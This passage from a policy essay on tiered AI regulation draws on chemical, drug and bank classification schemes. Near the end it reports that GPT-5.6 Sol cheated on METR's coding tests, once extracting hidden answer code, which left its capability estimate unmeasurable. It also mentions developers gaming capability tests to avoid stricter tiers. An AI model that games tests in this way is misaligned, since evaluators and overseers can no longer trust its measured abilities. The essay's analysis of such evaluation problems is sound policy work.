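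An AI assessor facing this kind of review would have to explain every choice that could change its finding. GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's biology test, for example, depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. A court following the titanium dioxide ruling wouldn't decide how refusals should be counted, but it could annul a designation if the assessor hadn't explained why it counted them as it did.

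The General Court's second objection was that a substance can be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. It thought the tumours came from the quantity of particles in the lungs rather than from titanium dioxide itself. Ćapeta argued that a substance's physical form could be part of its hazard. The Court of Justice left this question open because the first objection was enough to decide the case.

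An AI developer could make a similar argument. Some models can find serious software flaws only when connected to good tools and left to run for many hours, so the developer could claim that the hazard comes from the tools. Lawmakers could avoid much of this dispute by defining capability to include what a model can do with tools that an attacker could plausibly obtain.

Kila, a lawyer at Fieldfisher, calls the ruling a significant win for industry. The campaign group foodwatch warns in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* that the ruling could encourage companies to challenge more hazard classifications. The warning is reasonable. Nine years after France's proposal, the EU had no cancer classification for the powder because of a gap in the experts' reasoning, not because anyone had found the powder safe.

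### When the science binds the decision-maker

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts controlled drugs into five schedules and gives two departments a role in scheduling them. The strictest schedule, Schedule I, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use and no accepted way to use them safely under medical supervision. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Department of Justice, normally makes scheduling decisions. Before it starts proceedings to control a drug or remove all controls from one, it must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation.

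The Act makes the recommendations of the health department (HHS) "binding" on scientific and medical matters. If HHS advises against controlling a drug at all, the DEA can't control it. Marks (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, traces this arrangement to a compromise in Congress after scientists and doctors worried about giving the Attorney General final authority over drugs.

HHS can therefore prevent controls, but it can't make the DEA impose them. An AI law could likewise let experts block a designation but not compel one, or the reverse. The power to block would protect developers from a government that wanted to single out a company. The public would be better protected by a power to compel, in case the government didn't want to upset a company. Lawmakers who fear both problems would have to give experts both powers, and with them most of the decision.

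The US health department (HHS) and the DEA have disagreed about how long a "binding" scientific finding stays binding. In 2023, HHS recommended moving marijuana from Schedule I to the less strict Schedule III. The DEA argued that HHS's scientific findings bound it only at the start of the process, while HHS argued that they were binding throughout. *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, took a middle position, concluding that the findings bind the DEA until it formally proposes a new rule. After that, the DEA has to hold a hearing at which anyone can submit contrary evidence, and the hearing would make little sense if the agency had to ignore that evidence. Even then, the DEA must give HHS's findings "significant deference" and can't assess the science afresh.

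The advisers decided that one of the health department's most important conclusions, that marijuana has a "currently accepted medical use", was not binding. The department (HHS) had cited more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend marijuana and some credible scientific support for using it to treat pain, nausea and loss of appetite. The credibility of those studies is a scientific matter, but how many doctors or states must accept a treatment before it counts as "accepted" is closer to a legal question, so the overall conclusion was not for HHS alone to reach.

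The two departments had also used different tests. The DEA accepted a medical use only if the drug had full regulatory approval or passed the agency's own five-part test, which relied on scientific evidence and expert opinion. HHS added a test that gave weight to doctors' actual practice. The legal advisers agreed with HHS that the DEA's approach was too narrow. Similarly, a law that made an expert body's AI test results binding would settle little if another agency could still decide what counted as "advanced" cyber capability.

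Opponents of the marijuana proposal have since attacked the change of test. MMJ International Holdings' *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes* (2026) claims that the new test came about ten months into the review, from outside the scientific staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the HHS agency that does these evaluations. It also says a senior FDA official testified that marijuana would not have passed the old test. The company is developing cannabis-based medicines, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

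The dispute continues more than three years after the health department's recommendation. In April 2026, the DEA moved FDA-approved marijuana products and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III (The National Law Review, *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused*, 2026). The DEA held hearings on the remaining marijuana products in June and July, and by 7 November the parties had filed their last briefs and were waiting for the judge's recommendation. Opponents are also challenging the April rule in court, where the final briefs are not due until February 2027 (The Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 2026).

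The two agencies rarely disagree as openly as they have over marijuana, an unusually contested drug. GAO found in September 2026 that the DEA's final decision had matched HHS's recommendation in all 84 cases where a comparison was possible, according to Mondaq's *"Marijuana" Rescheduling Delayed, Again* (2026). This could mean that the binding rule works and the DEA follows the science, or that HHS tends to recommend what the DEA wants.

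Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) summarises Marks's account of how MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, entered Schedule I. He says HHS consulted no expert panel and "merely repeated" the DEA's conclusions, even though medical experts disagreed with them. One case can't explain the other 84, but it shows that a binding finding is only a check if the assessor does its own assessment. GAO also found that the FDA had no formal procedures for its staff's evaluations, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether staff made their own assessment.

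The binding rule also has an exception. If certain treaties require the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General can do so without the usual findings or procedures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* explains. A vote at the UN commission can therefore bypass the division of work that Congress set up. The Attorney General can also schedule drugs temporarily in emergencies.

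### What IARC's groups mean

IARC brings together independent experts to review the published evidence on whether a substance, mixture or activity causes cancer. The experts assign each to one of four groups, but IARC does not regulate anything itself.

| Group | Meaning | One way to qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence from studies of people | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
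| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals | Glyphosate |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in animals | Titanium dioxide |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak or incomplete for another group | Caffeine |

Evidence about how a substance acts in the body can also change its group. According to *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (Schubauer-Berigan, 2019), a substance with sufficient evidence in animals normally goes in Group 2B. It moves up to Group 2A if strong evidence from human cells or tissues supports the result, or down to Group 3 if strong evidence shows that the process causing the animals' tumours doesn't operate in people.

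IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence for both is convincing. But in 2015 WHO cited estimates that about a million cancer deaths a year were attributable to smoking, and about 34,000 to diets high in processed meat.

IARC has good reason to leave out the size of the risk, which depends on how much of a substance people encounter. That amount varies from place to place and is often unknown. IARC also identifies hazards even when they seem to pose little risk in some settings, because many people may be exposed at low levels. To make the distinction between hazard and risk clearer, it changed the title of its reports in 2019 from the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards", according to its *Preamble*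 (2019).

A scheme that ranked AI models by the strength of the evidence could put a model with a well-proven but modest ability above one that might be able to help design a new pathogen. That order would make sense for deciding which findings to trust, but not for deciding which developers should face the strictest duties.

### How a finding reaches the Proposition 65 list

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires the state to keep a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to a listed chemical. This duty starts a year after the chemical is listed.

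IARC's findings are one route onto the list. When IARC identifies a chemical as a carcinogen, the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) checks whether the finding qualifies and, if it does, announces that it intends to list the chemical. Findings in Groups 1 and 2A generally qualify, and so do those in Group 2B if there is sufficient evidence that the chemical causes cancer in animals. People can comment on whether IARC made a finding of the right kind, but OEHHA won't consider arguments that IARC got the science wrong. If the finding qualifies, OEHHA has to list the chemical.

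Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, tested this rule. In March 2015 IARC placed it in Group 2A, and in September OEHHA announced its intention to list it. OEHHA had previously reviewed glyphosate itself to set a drinking water goal, and Monsanto's complaint against the state quoted the office's conclusion that the chemical was "unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans". The law nevertheless required the state to act on IARC's classification rather than its own scientists' conclusion.

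The EU's Committee for Risk Assessment classifies hazards, as IARC does, yet it found in both 2017 and 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Confusion of hazard with risk therefore does not fully explain the disagreement. Part of it came from the evidence each body used, since IARC relies on public studies while EU regulators also consider studies that companies submit privately. EU regulators treated IARC's finding as one source among many, whereas in California it was enough on its own to have glyphosate listed as a carcinogen.

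Monsanto argued that California had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to IARC, a foreign body. The trial court disagreed, reasoning that voters and the legislature had made the basic policy choice and that IARC made only a "highly-technical, fact-finding decision", according to Mintz's *California's Prop 65 More Form Over Substance* (2017). An appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2018. It noted that voters had passed Proposition 65 partly because they felt that state agencies had failed to protect them, as The Daily Intake's *California Court Upholds Labor Code Listing Mechanism in Monsanto Glyphosate Case* (2018) reports. The state's Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to *California Supreme Court Denies Hearing for Monsanto Challenge to Prop 65* by NRDC, an environmental group that was a party to the case.

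The courts had treated glyphosate's listing as lawful, but businesses could still challenge the resulting duty to warn. Farming groups and Monsanto argued in federal court that the warning would force them to make a misleading statement, violating the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In February 2018, a federal judge blocked the warning requirement while the case continued. The National Law Review's *California Court Upholds Labor Code Listing Mechanism in Monsanto Glyphosate Case* (2018) described the eventual outcome as unclear.

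The judge made the block permanent in 2020, and a federal appeal court upheld that decision two to one in November 2023. The majority found that the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial, because most other regulators disagreed with IARC, but it did not decide whether IARC was right. Glyphosate therefore stayed on the list, but California could not make companies tell customers that glyphosate was a known carcinogen.

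Free-speech arguments would be strongest against an AI law that required a developer to describe its own model as dangerous. A duty to test the model or protect it from theft doesn't force the developer to express an opinion, so disagreement among scientists would be less likely to defeat it. The two federal decisions therefore matter more for deciding which duties to impose than for deciding what should trigger them.

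### Where the dispute moves

Automatic listing worked as California's voters wanted, because no company could persuade a governor or an agency to keep glyphosate off the list on the grounds that it was valuable to farmers. Canada's cabinet could refuse to list marine fish on economic grounds, and it usually did refuse to list them. But this discretion gave the fishing industry less reason to attack the committee's science, including its population estimates, than if the committee's ratings had listed fish automatically.

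IARC faced such pressure after the glyphosate finding. In February 2018, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the agency's methods and its review of the chemical. Lawsuits by people with cancer had also made the finding more consequential, so the pressure can't be attributed to Proposition 65 alone. Still, companies that can't ask a government to reject a finding have a stronger incentive to discredit the scientists who made it.

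Automatic effect also makes the assessor's methods part of the law. When IARC changed how it uses evidence from human cells in 2019, it changed which chemicals might qualify for California's list, without any vote in California on the new method. The appeal court accepted this kind of arrangement, but AI evaluation methods are much less settled than cancer research. An AI assessor that replaced an outdated hacking test could immediately move several developers into a higher tier. Lawmakers could prevent this by writing the method into the statute, but the test would then soon become outdated and perhaps easy to prepare for.

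Secrecy would make an automatic rule harder to defend. IARC publishes its reasons, so Monsanto could challenge them and a judge could read them. If an AI finding depended on a classified benchmark, as it would under Executive Order 14409, neither the developer nor an ordinary court could check whether the assessor had considered the relevant factors. A judge with security clearance could examine the evidence in private, but would have less help from outside scientists to spot a mistake like the one over titanium dioxide.

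Proposition 65 makes automatic listing less rigid by exempting a business from giving a cancer warning if it can show that people's exposure is below a level that poses no significant risk. The state defines that level as one extra case of cancer for every 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime, and for glyphosate it set the level at 1,100 micrograms a day. The hazard finding puts the chemical on the list, and the amount of exposure determines whether a particular business has to warn anyone. An AI law could similarly designate a model automatically because of what it can do, then relieve its developer of some duties if an outside reviewer found that the safeguards worked. The developer could then seek lighter duties without disputing the hazard finding, although it would need better evidence about its safeguards than most developers can now provide.

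## What should separate one tier from the next?

A tiered law has to define what puts a model or developer in each tier, whether expert findings bind the government or only advise it. Lawmakers can use figures that are easy to check early, such as training compute and spending, or evidence closer to the harm itself, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. No criterion is both easy to check early and close to the harm. Compute and spending are good enough for deciding whom to examine and what precautions to require during training, but the heaviest duties need to be based on evidence about what a model can do.

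### Comparing the criteria

| Criterion | How well it tracks hazard | When officials can know it | Cost to check | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well over time | Before training, as an estimate | Low | Stay just below the line, or leave some training out of the count |
| Revenue or spending | Loosely, because the most capable models are expensive | Every year, and earlier for planned spending | Low | Divide spending among several companies |
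| Number of users | Well for harms that grow with use, poorly for rare misuse | After release | Low | Count users narrowly |
| General benchmark scores | Moderately | During training at the earliest | Moderate | Test with weak prompts or tools |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Most directly | During training, but more reliably afterwards | High | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to refuse |
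| Risk remaining after safeguards | Measures risk, not hazard | Shortly before release, and it changes later | Highest | Assume that safeguards are strong and attackers weak |

User numbers are a good guide to some harms. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong medical advice, it will do more damage with 200 million users than with 200,000. But one user with a capable enough model might be able to start an epidemic, so a small user base doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that the way people use a model usually can't define a tier on its own.

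General benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics or programming, cost less than dangerous-capability tests, and developers run them anyway. Caputo and colleagues note that skill on these tests may carry over to dangerous fields. They also warn that models have "jagged" abilities, strong at one task and weak at another, so a model with an ordinary overall score could still be unusually good at planning laboratory work.

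Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring hazard, but using them as a trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that developers would avoid investigating or disclosing dangerous properties if a discovery brought them under regulation. This matters because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. A law could weaken this incentive by requiring every developer above a compute or spending threshold to run the tests, whatever it expects to find, but it could not easily make developers test thoroughly.

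Risk remaining after safeguards is the most relevant criterion in principle, since it accounts for everything that makes harm more or less likely. But using it to separate tiers is circular. Suppose a developer adds filters that stop most people from using its model for hacking, and this moves the model to a lower tier. If the lower tier doesn't require filters, the developer can remove them. A law can avoid this problem by basing the tier on hazard and reducing the duties when safeguards are good, much as Proposition 65 reduces them when exposure is low. Caputo and colleagues add that if attackers can remove or get around the safeguards, an extremely capable model may pose an unacceptable risk whatever its developer does.

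Lawmakers could also separate tiers by novelty. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals made in the country, and any chemical not on the list counts as new and faces extra rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that an AI law could likewise target models whose abilities regulators don't yet understand. A model would leave the tier once regulators understood its abilities. This would suit duties to test and report, but novelty is a poor basis for duties that restrict access, because a model can be well understood and still very dangerous.

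### How a compute threshold goes out of date

A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts because it has to book the computers. If it plans to run 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the total will be just over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nobody can measure the model's capabilities that early.

The link between compute and capability weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*g*<sup>t</sup> in *t* years. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>26</sup>/9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years. About five weeks after that, the compute required will fall below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

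The yearly gain is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of five to fourteen months. Two years later, a capability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the slow end of that range and 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the fast end. These figures are for how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities could fall at a different rate.

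Progress can also come in jumps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which performs better when it has more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that Noam Brown of OpenAI compared this approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. That figure is one researcher's claim in a lecture, not a yearly rate. Still, a threshold based on training compute would miss any gain from thinking time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little compute to meet the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold then under debate in California.

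Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers once spent about 99% of it on pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. By mid-2025, later stages of training took perhaps 10% to 20%. Lawmakers now have to decide whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. If a model keeps learning after release, the total may never stop growing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers can answer these questions, but expect states to answer them differently, so a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

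A fixed compute threshold can also catch too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some whose models are far from the most advanced. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models would therefore raise the threshold over time, while one who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability would lower it. The choice depends on the tier's purpose, so regulators can't make it from evidence about efficiency alone.

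Updating the number may not be enough either. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the United States once controlled supercomputer exports by the machines' theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

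### Should any one criterion be enough?

Lawmakers who use several criteria have to decide whether a developer must meet all of them or only one. The FRONTIER Act places a developer in its top tier only if the developer meets both a revenue test ($5 billion) and a spending test ($10 billion). The table applies both approaches to four invented developers, each of which has trained a model large enough for the bill to cover.

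| Developer | Revenue | Development spending | Both tests required | Either test enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $8 billion | $15 billion | Top tier | Top tier |
| Research company with no product | None | $12 billion | Lower tier | Top tier |
| Supermarket chain with its own model | $300 billion | $2 billion | Lower tier | Top tier |
| Start-up | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | Lower tier | Lower tier |

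King's proposal to accept either test would cover the research company, but also the supermarket, whose revenue has little to do with AI. In this case, lawmakers could cover the research company and exclude the supermarket by using spending alone.

California tried both approaches in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or enough compute to match the performance expected of a model trained with that much in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient models that stayed below the compute threshold. After companies objected that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The cost requirement would have excluded no models at first, because 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP already cost more than that, but it would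 have excluded more of them as compute became cheaper.

Whether a model must fail one test or all of them to enter the higher tier matters more as the number of tests grows. Suppose a law uses three tests, each of which misses 20% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and suppose their errors are unrelated. If failing any one test is enough, the law misses 0.8% of hazardous models but flags 27% of harmless ones. If a model has to fail all three, the law flags 0.1% of harmless models but misses 49% of hazardous ones. Real tests share some weaknesses, so the difference would be less extreme. Requiring three failures would also make the higher tier easier to evade, since a developer would need to manipulate only one result.

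### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators combine many indicators into a single score for each global systemically important bank, meaning one whose failure could damage the world economy. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, publishes a list of these banks every November. Those with higher scores have to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money so that they can absorb larger losses.

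The method comes from *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international rulebook. It measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely the bank is to fail, so in the terms used for AI it is closer to a measure of hazard than of risk. The score combines 13 indicators in five categories, and each category contributes 20%.

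For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies the result by 10,000. The sample's total exposures, a broad measure of size, were €110,585 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank with exposures of €2,765 billion has 2.5% of the total, so it scores 250 for size. The table gives a hypothetical bank's scores for all the indicators.

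| Category | Indicators, with their share of the final score | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 250 | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad and liabilities abroad (10% each) | 300, 260 | 280 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities issued (6.67% each) | 220, 240, 200 | 220 |
| Difficulty of replacing the bank | Assets held for clients and payments (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) | 1,500, 600, 500, 700 | 900, reduced to 500 |
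| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | 350, 250, 300 | 300 |

The bank's final score is the average of its five category scores, (250 + 280 + 220 + 500 + 300)/5 = 310, which puts it in the second of five tiers, or buckets. A bank in that tier must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its assets after regulators have weighted them for risk. If this bank's weighted assets are €800 billion, it needs an extra €12 billion.

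| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in bucket 4. Regulators try to keep bucket 5 empty to discourage banks from growing into it, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). If a bank outgrew bucket 4, the committee's rules would add further buckets with higher requirements. An AI law could also include an empty top tier, so that developers would know what duties a more hazardous model would bring before they built one.

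The invented bank benefits from a cap on the fourth category, which measures how hard it would be for other banks to take over a bank's services. The committee capped this category at 500 points after finding in 2013 that it affected the dominant banks more than intended. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 390 and need €16 billion. *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* reports that the cap also saved JPMorgan and Citigroup from higher requirements. The committee had hoped to remove the cap at its next review, but that review has stalled. A formula makes the scoring predictable, but people still have to choose the weights and decide which results look wrong.

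Supervisors can also override the score in exceptional cases. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs more evidence to ask for a higher one. This guards against supervisors favouring their own country's banks or being hostile to foreign ones. An international AI scheme might need the same rule, since a government could want to protect its own developers.

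The method partly solves the problem of thresholds that go out of date, because a bank's score depends on its share of the total. Exposures of €2,765 billion would have scored 417 for size at the end of 2013, compared with 250 now. One of the American formulas instead uses fixed coefficients, which the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 to adjust (Federal Register, 2026). The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* argues that a one-time adjustment of 20% is far below the economy's 91% nominal growth since the Fed set the coefficients. The Forum lobbies for the largest American banks, which would gain from a bigger adjustment, but it is right that growth alone can raise a bank's score under a fixed formula.

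Scoring AI models by their share of a total would be a mistake, because if every leading model became twice as good at hacking, their shares would stay the same while the danger grew. Averaging across hazards would also be a mistake. A model that scored 90 out of 100 for biological hazard and 10 for each of three others would average 30, and could look safer than one that scored 40 for all four. The Red List's rule of using the worst single result fits AI hazards better. Within one hazard, a weighted score could still help combine several imperfect tests of the same ability.

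### Matching duties to the hazard

A developer's extra duties should depend on the hazard that put its model in the tier. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the law could require its developer to limit the full version to vetted users and give software makers time to repair those flaws. These duties would do nothing about a model that can help a novice grow a pathogen, for which filters on biology requests matter more. Imposing both sets of duties on both models would waste money and stop some students from getting harmless answers about biology. For a model that can speed up AI research, the developer's own use may be the main concern, so monitoring would have to start before release.

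Caputo and colleagues want protection against theft to begin as soon as the developer starts training a model likely to be hazardous. At that stage, the hazard level is only a forecast based on compute, data and the model's design. A law can therefore require secure storage and regular testing on the basis of compute, then use the test results to set duties for particular hazards. If the forecast was too high, the developer has protected and tested a harmless model, which is a much smaller loss than keeping it off the market.

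Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to choose safeguards. A regulator can set a limit on risk and let the developer find the cheapest way to meet it, or it can require particular safeguards whatever they cost. The first approach encourages developers to invent better safeguards, but it needs reliable estimates of how much each one reduces risk. Until those exist, fixed requirements are easier to enforce. Protection against theft is a good candidate for such a requirement because it helps against most kinds of misuse.

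### Should the law regulate developers instead of models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should put companies, rather than models, into tiers. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They also mention alternatives, such as a threshold for compute spending alone, or one that a company could meet through either kind of spending.

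A good argument against setting tiers model by model is that the law could miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that a company failed to protect. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two of its models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one can carry out complicated plans and the other knows how to make a biological weapon.

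Regulating companies also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a duty to report on each "new" one invites arguments about which changes count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and also before taking any step likely to increase them substantially. Lawmakers would have to revise the threshold less often, because the group of companies that can spend $1 billion changes more slowly than the technology.

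Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The law can approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does after shipping it. AI has something in common with both. A company can weaken its safeguards after releasing a model, but supervising the company does little to control a model it has already published for anyone to download.

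A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one, and that few companies could be at the forefront of AI without regulators noticing. This is convincing for the largest developers.

If dangerous abilities become cheap, developers that spend far less than $1 billion could build models able to help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest companies would still need special rules. Their own example of o1-mini shows that small models can be very capable, which makes compute a poor guide to capability. The same progress could eventually make spending a poor guide too. The EU's upper tier, by contrast, can include a capable model whatever its developer has spent.

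A spending threshold also can't distinguish a large company with a dangerous model from one whose models are harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this, saying it might be reasonable to place duties on any developer whose system clearly has highly dangerous abilities, if lawmakers proceed cautiously. The two approaches are therefore compatible. A company's size can determine its duties on security, staff and internal controls, while a finding about a model's hazard can add restrictions to match, whatever the developer's size.

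### Updates, downgrades and borderline cases

A legislature can let an agency update the criteria, but in the United States this takes from several months to several years. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and allow 30 to 60 days before the new rule takes effect, although it can skip some steps for good cause. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* advises Congress to state clearly what the agency may change. Power to change a compute threshold, for example, might not include power to replace it with a capability test.

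Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying each model before training, at points during it, after each main stage, and again after release if the model or the threats change. A new way to get around safeguards could be reason enough to reclassify a model. Retesting every old model whenever someone invents a better tool would be expensive, so they suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group. They caution that nobody has yet established whether models with similar compute and data respond alike.

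Under the rules for global systemically important banks, increases in requirements take effect more slowly than reductions. On 25 November 2026, BNP Paribas moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved from bucket 2 to bucket 1 (Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, 2026). BNP Paribas's higher requirement is based on data from the end of 2025 but starts on 1 January 2028 (Boursorama, *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR*, 2026). A lower requirement normally takes effect at once, unless the national authority delays it (Financial Stability Board, *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, 2025).

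For AI, the reverse order would usually be safer. A bank needs time to raise billions in capital, and rushing could cause the trouble regulators want to prevent. An AI developer can restrict access to a model much faster, and a two-year wait could last longer than the model stays on the market. Downgrades deserve more caution, because a developer that drops its safeguards may not be able to undo the result, especially if it publishes the model. The developer should have to show what has changed, for example that the original test was faulty or that software makers have repaired the flaws the model could exploit. The arrival of more capable models shouldn't be enough to justify a downgrade.

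Any boundary treats similar cases differently. A score of 329.4 is rounded down to 329 and keeps a bank in bucket 2, while a score of 329.5 is rounded up to 330 and puts it in bucket 3. The invented bank with €800 billion in weighted assets would have to hold €4 billion in extra capital because of that tenth of a point. More tiers with smaller differences between them would reduce such jumps, but assessors would then have to make finer distinctions than AI tests may allow.

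Because capability tests are inexact, Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer below each boundary, with a larger buffer where measurements are less certain or the tier is more dangerous. If the top tier starts at a score of 80 and the test could be wrong by 5 points, a model that scores 76 would go into the top tier. A developer that disagreed could pay for a more precise test. The law could also set a lower score for leaving the tier than for entering it, perhaps 70, so that a model whose results vary between 74 and 76 doesn't change tiers with each test.

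## How reliable are assessments of AI capability, and what should follow from their errors?

A safety buffer of 5 points works only if assessors know that their test is usually right to within 5 points. With AI models they often don't, because changing the scoring rule or test software can shift a result by far more than that. A high score on a carefully run test is good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one. An unreliable test can still be much better than no test, as long as lawmakers decide in advance what officials should do with doubtful results. That decision depends on how much worse it is to miss a hazardous model than to burden a harmless one.

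### When the method changes the answer

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the hours a person would need, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

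Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
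|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer reports that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would mean Sol could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

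It isn't obvious which scoring rule suits a hazard assessment. An answer copied from the test's own files shouldn't count as evidence that Sol can do a week of honest programming, but getting at hidden files is some evidence that it can break into computers. A law with a 40-hour threshold would have to specify the scoring rule, because otherwise the assessors' choice of rule would determine the model's tier.

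METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgment seems reasonable, but METR's own measurement was inconclusive, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it.

The software used to run a test can affect the result as much as the scoring does. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A program called a harness connects the model to the games and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to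 the next and condenses long histories, its best score was 99.9%.

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

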